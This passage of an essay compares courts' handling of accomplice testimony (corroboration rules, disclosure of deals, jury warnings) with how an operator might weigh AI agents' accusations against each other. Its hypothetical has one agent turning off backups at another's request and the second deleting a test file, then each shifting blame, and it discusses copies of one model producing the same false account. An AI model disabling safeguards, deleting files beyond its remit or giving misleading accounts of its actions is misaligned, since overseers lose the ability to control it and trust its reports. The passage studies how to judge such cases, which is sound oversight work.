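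*Crawford* also does not protect a defendant from an accomplice who is willing to testify. The man who blamed Adams testified in court, which would satisfy the rule today. When such witnesses testify, courts rely on corroboration, disclosure and warnings.

### Evidence that connects the defendant to the crime

Section 1111 of California's Penal Code bars a conviction on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the crime. Evidence that merely shows the crime happened, or how, is not enough. An accomplice can describe a crime accurately and still name the wrong person. The restriction answers this old objection to corroboration, which the supergrass trials illustrate.

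In Williamson's case, the police had the kind of evidence California requires, independent of what Harris told them. The luggage in the car bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and the rental agreement listed him as a driver.

California courts also don't allow one accomplice to corroborate another. Under this rule, Ralph Frye's statement could not have corroborated Gayle Potter's accusation against Joseph Burrows. But the corroborating evidence can be slight, and it is often easy to find against someone who had spent time with the accuser, as Adams had on the day of the murder.

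Suppose A's accusation against B has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the log shows that B was working in the repository that day. B was certain to be there if it deleted the file and had a 50 percent chance of being there if it didn't, so the log entry has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3, which raises the judge's belief that B did it from 50 to 75 percent. That is too high if A chose to blame B because the log showed B there.

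In United States federal courts, a jury may convict on an accomplice's testimony alone if it believes the accomplice. In Italy, article 192 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires judges to assess a co-accused's statement together with other evidence that confirms its reliability. Italian courts look for evidence that points to the particular defendant, but they accept a second accomplice's statement as corroboration if it is independent of the first, which California courts don't.

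Courts can easily disagree about how to apply the Italian rule. In 1988, Leonardo Marino confessed to driving the getaway car in the murder of a police commissioner, Luigi Calabresi, 16 years earlier, and named three former political comrades. Over the next nine years, courts convicted the three men, set the convictions aside, acquitted them and convicted them again. Much of the argument was about whether any independent evidence supported Marino's account. The three men were each sentenced to 22 years, but Marino went unpunished because the time limit for punishing him had run out.

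A rule requiring corroboration should discourage some lies, because an accuser gains less from an unsupported accusation. But it also gives accusers a reason to fabricate evidence, as the thief-takers did when they planted a coin on Joshua Kidden. Nobody can count the wrongful convictions the rule prevents, because a case that fails for lack of corroboration looks the same whether the defendant was innocent or guilty.

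### Disclosing the deal and warning the jury

*Giglio v. United States* (1972) requires prosecutors to disclose a promise not to charge a witness in exchange for testimony, even if the prosecutor at trial doesn't know about it. The case against John Giglio depended on Robert Taliento, a bank teller who had taken part in the same fraud. One prosecutor had promised Taliento that he would not be charged if he testified. Taliento denied this at the trial, and a second prosecutor, who didn't know about the promise, told the jury there was none. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury was entitled to know about the promise.

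Disclosing a witness's reward to the jury doesn't remove the reward. Its value depends on jurors discounting rewarded testimony, which mock jurors did only some of the time. Disclosure also misses rewards that a witness hopes for but nobody has mentioned. The agent who interviewed Harris promised him no reward and said only that he would tell the prosecutor about any cooperation. Disclosing that conversation would reveal no deal, although Harris had good reason to expect one.

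Judges also warn jurors about accomplices. Under California's standard instruction, jurors should view an accomplice's incriminating testimony with caution. English judges had to warn juries about the danger of convicting on an accomplice's uncorroborated word until Parliament abolished the requirement in 1994, and they now decide case by case whether to give a warning. A warning is easier to follow than the instruction in *Bruton*, because jurors only have to give the testimony less weight, not forget it. But judges don't tell them how much less. In the experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, special instructions about informants did not affect verdicts.

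### The deleted file under these rules

Applying these rules to AI agents is only an analogy. Courts exclude some evidence to protect a person's rights, whereas an operator would borrow the rules to reach more accurate verdicts. Suppose agent A says, "I turned off the backups because B asked me to, and then B deleted the test file."

| Part of A's statement | Effect on A | Does it count as a statement against A's interest? | What would corroborate it against B |
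|---|---|---|---|
| "I turned off the backups" | adds to A's blame | yes, unless the log had already proved it | nothing, because it concerns only A |
| "because B asked me to" | reduces A's blame | no | B's message, in a record A can't edit |
| "B deleted the test file" | moves the blame to B | no | a log entry that identifies B's session |

The operator should question A and B separately, before either learns what the other has said. If B admits on its own that it asked A to turn off the backups, but says this was for a storage upgrade, the judge can accept that B made the request, because B had a reason to hide it. The agents still disagree about who deleted the file, and as in *Lee*, their agreement on other points doesn't settle that.

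The analogy with courts does not hold if the log is complete and neither agent can alter it, because the judge can then look up who ran the command. Courts rarely have such a record, and many of their rules exist to make up for the lack of one.

An agent's admission may also be weaker evidence than a person's. The exception for statements against interest is based on the assumption that speakers try to protect themselves, but some of the models that Mao and colleagues tested readily accepted blame for faults they hadn't caused.

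Separate questioning is also weaker if the agents are copies of one model. Two people who can't talk to each other will struggle to invent the same lie, but two copies may produce it because they reason alike. If two independent agents accuse B and each accusation has a likelihood ratio of 4, the judge's belief that B is guilty rises from 50 to 94 percent. If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the second accusation adds no evidence and the belief rises only to 80 percent. An operator could guard against this by adopting California's rule for accomplices and not letting one copy corroborate another.
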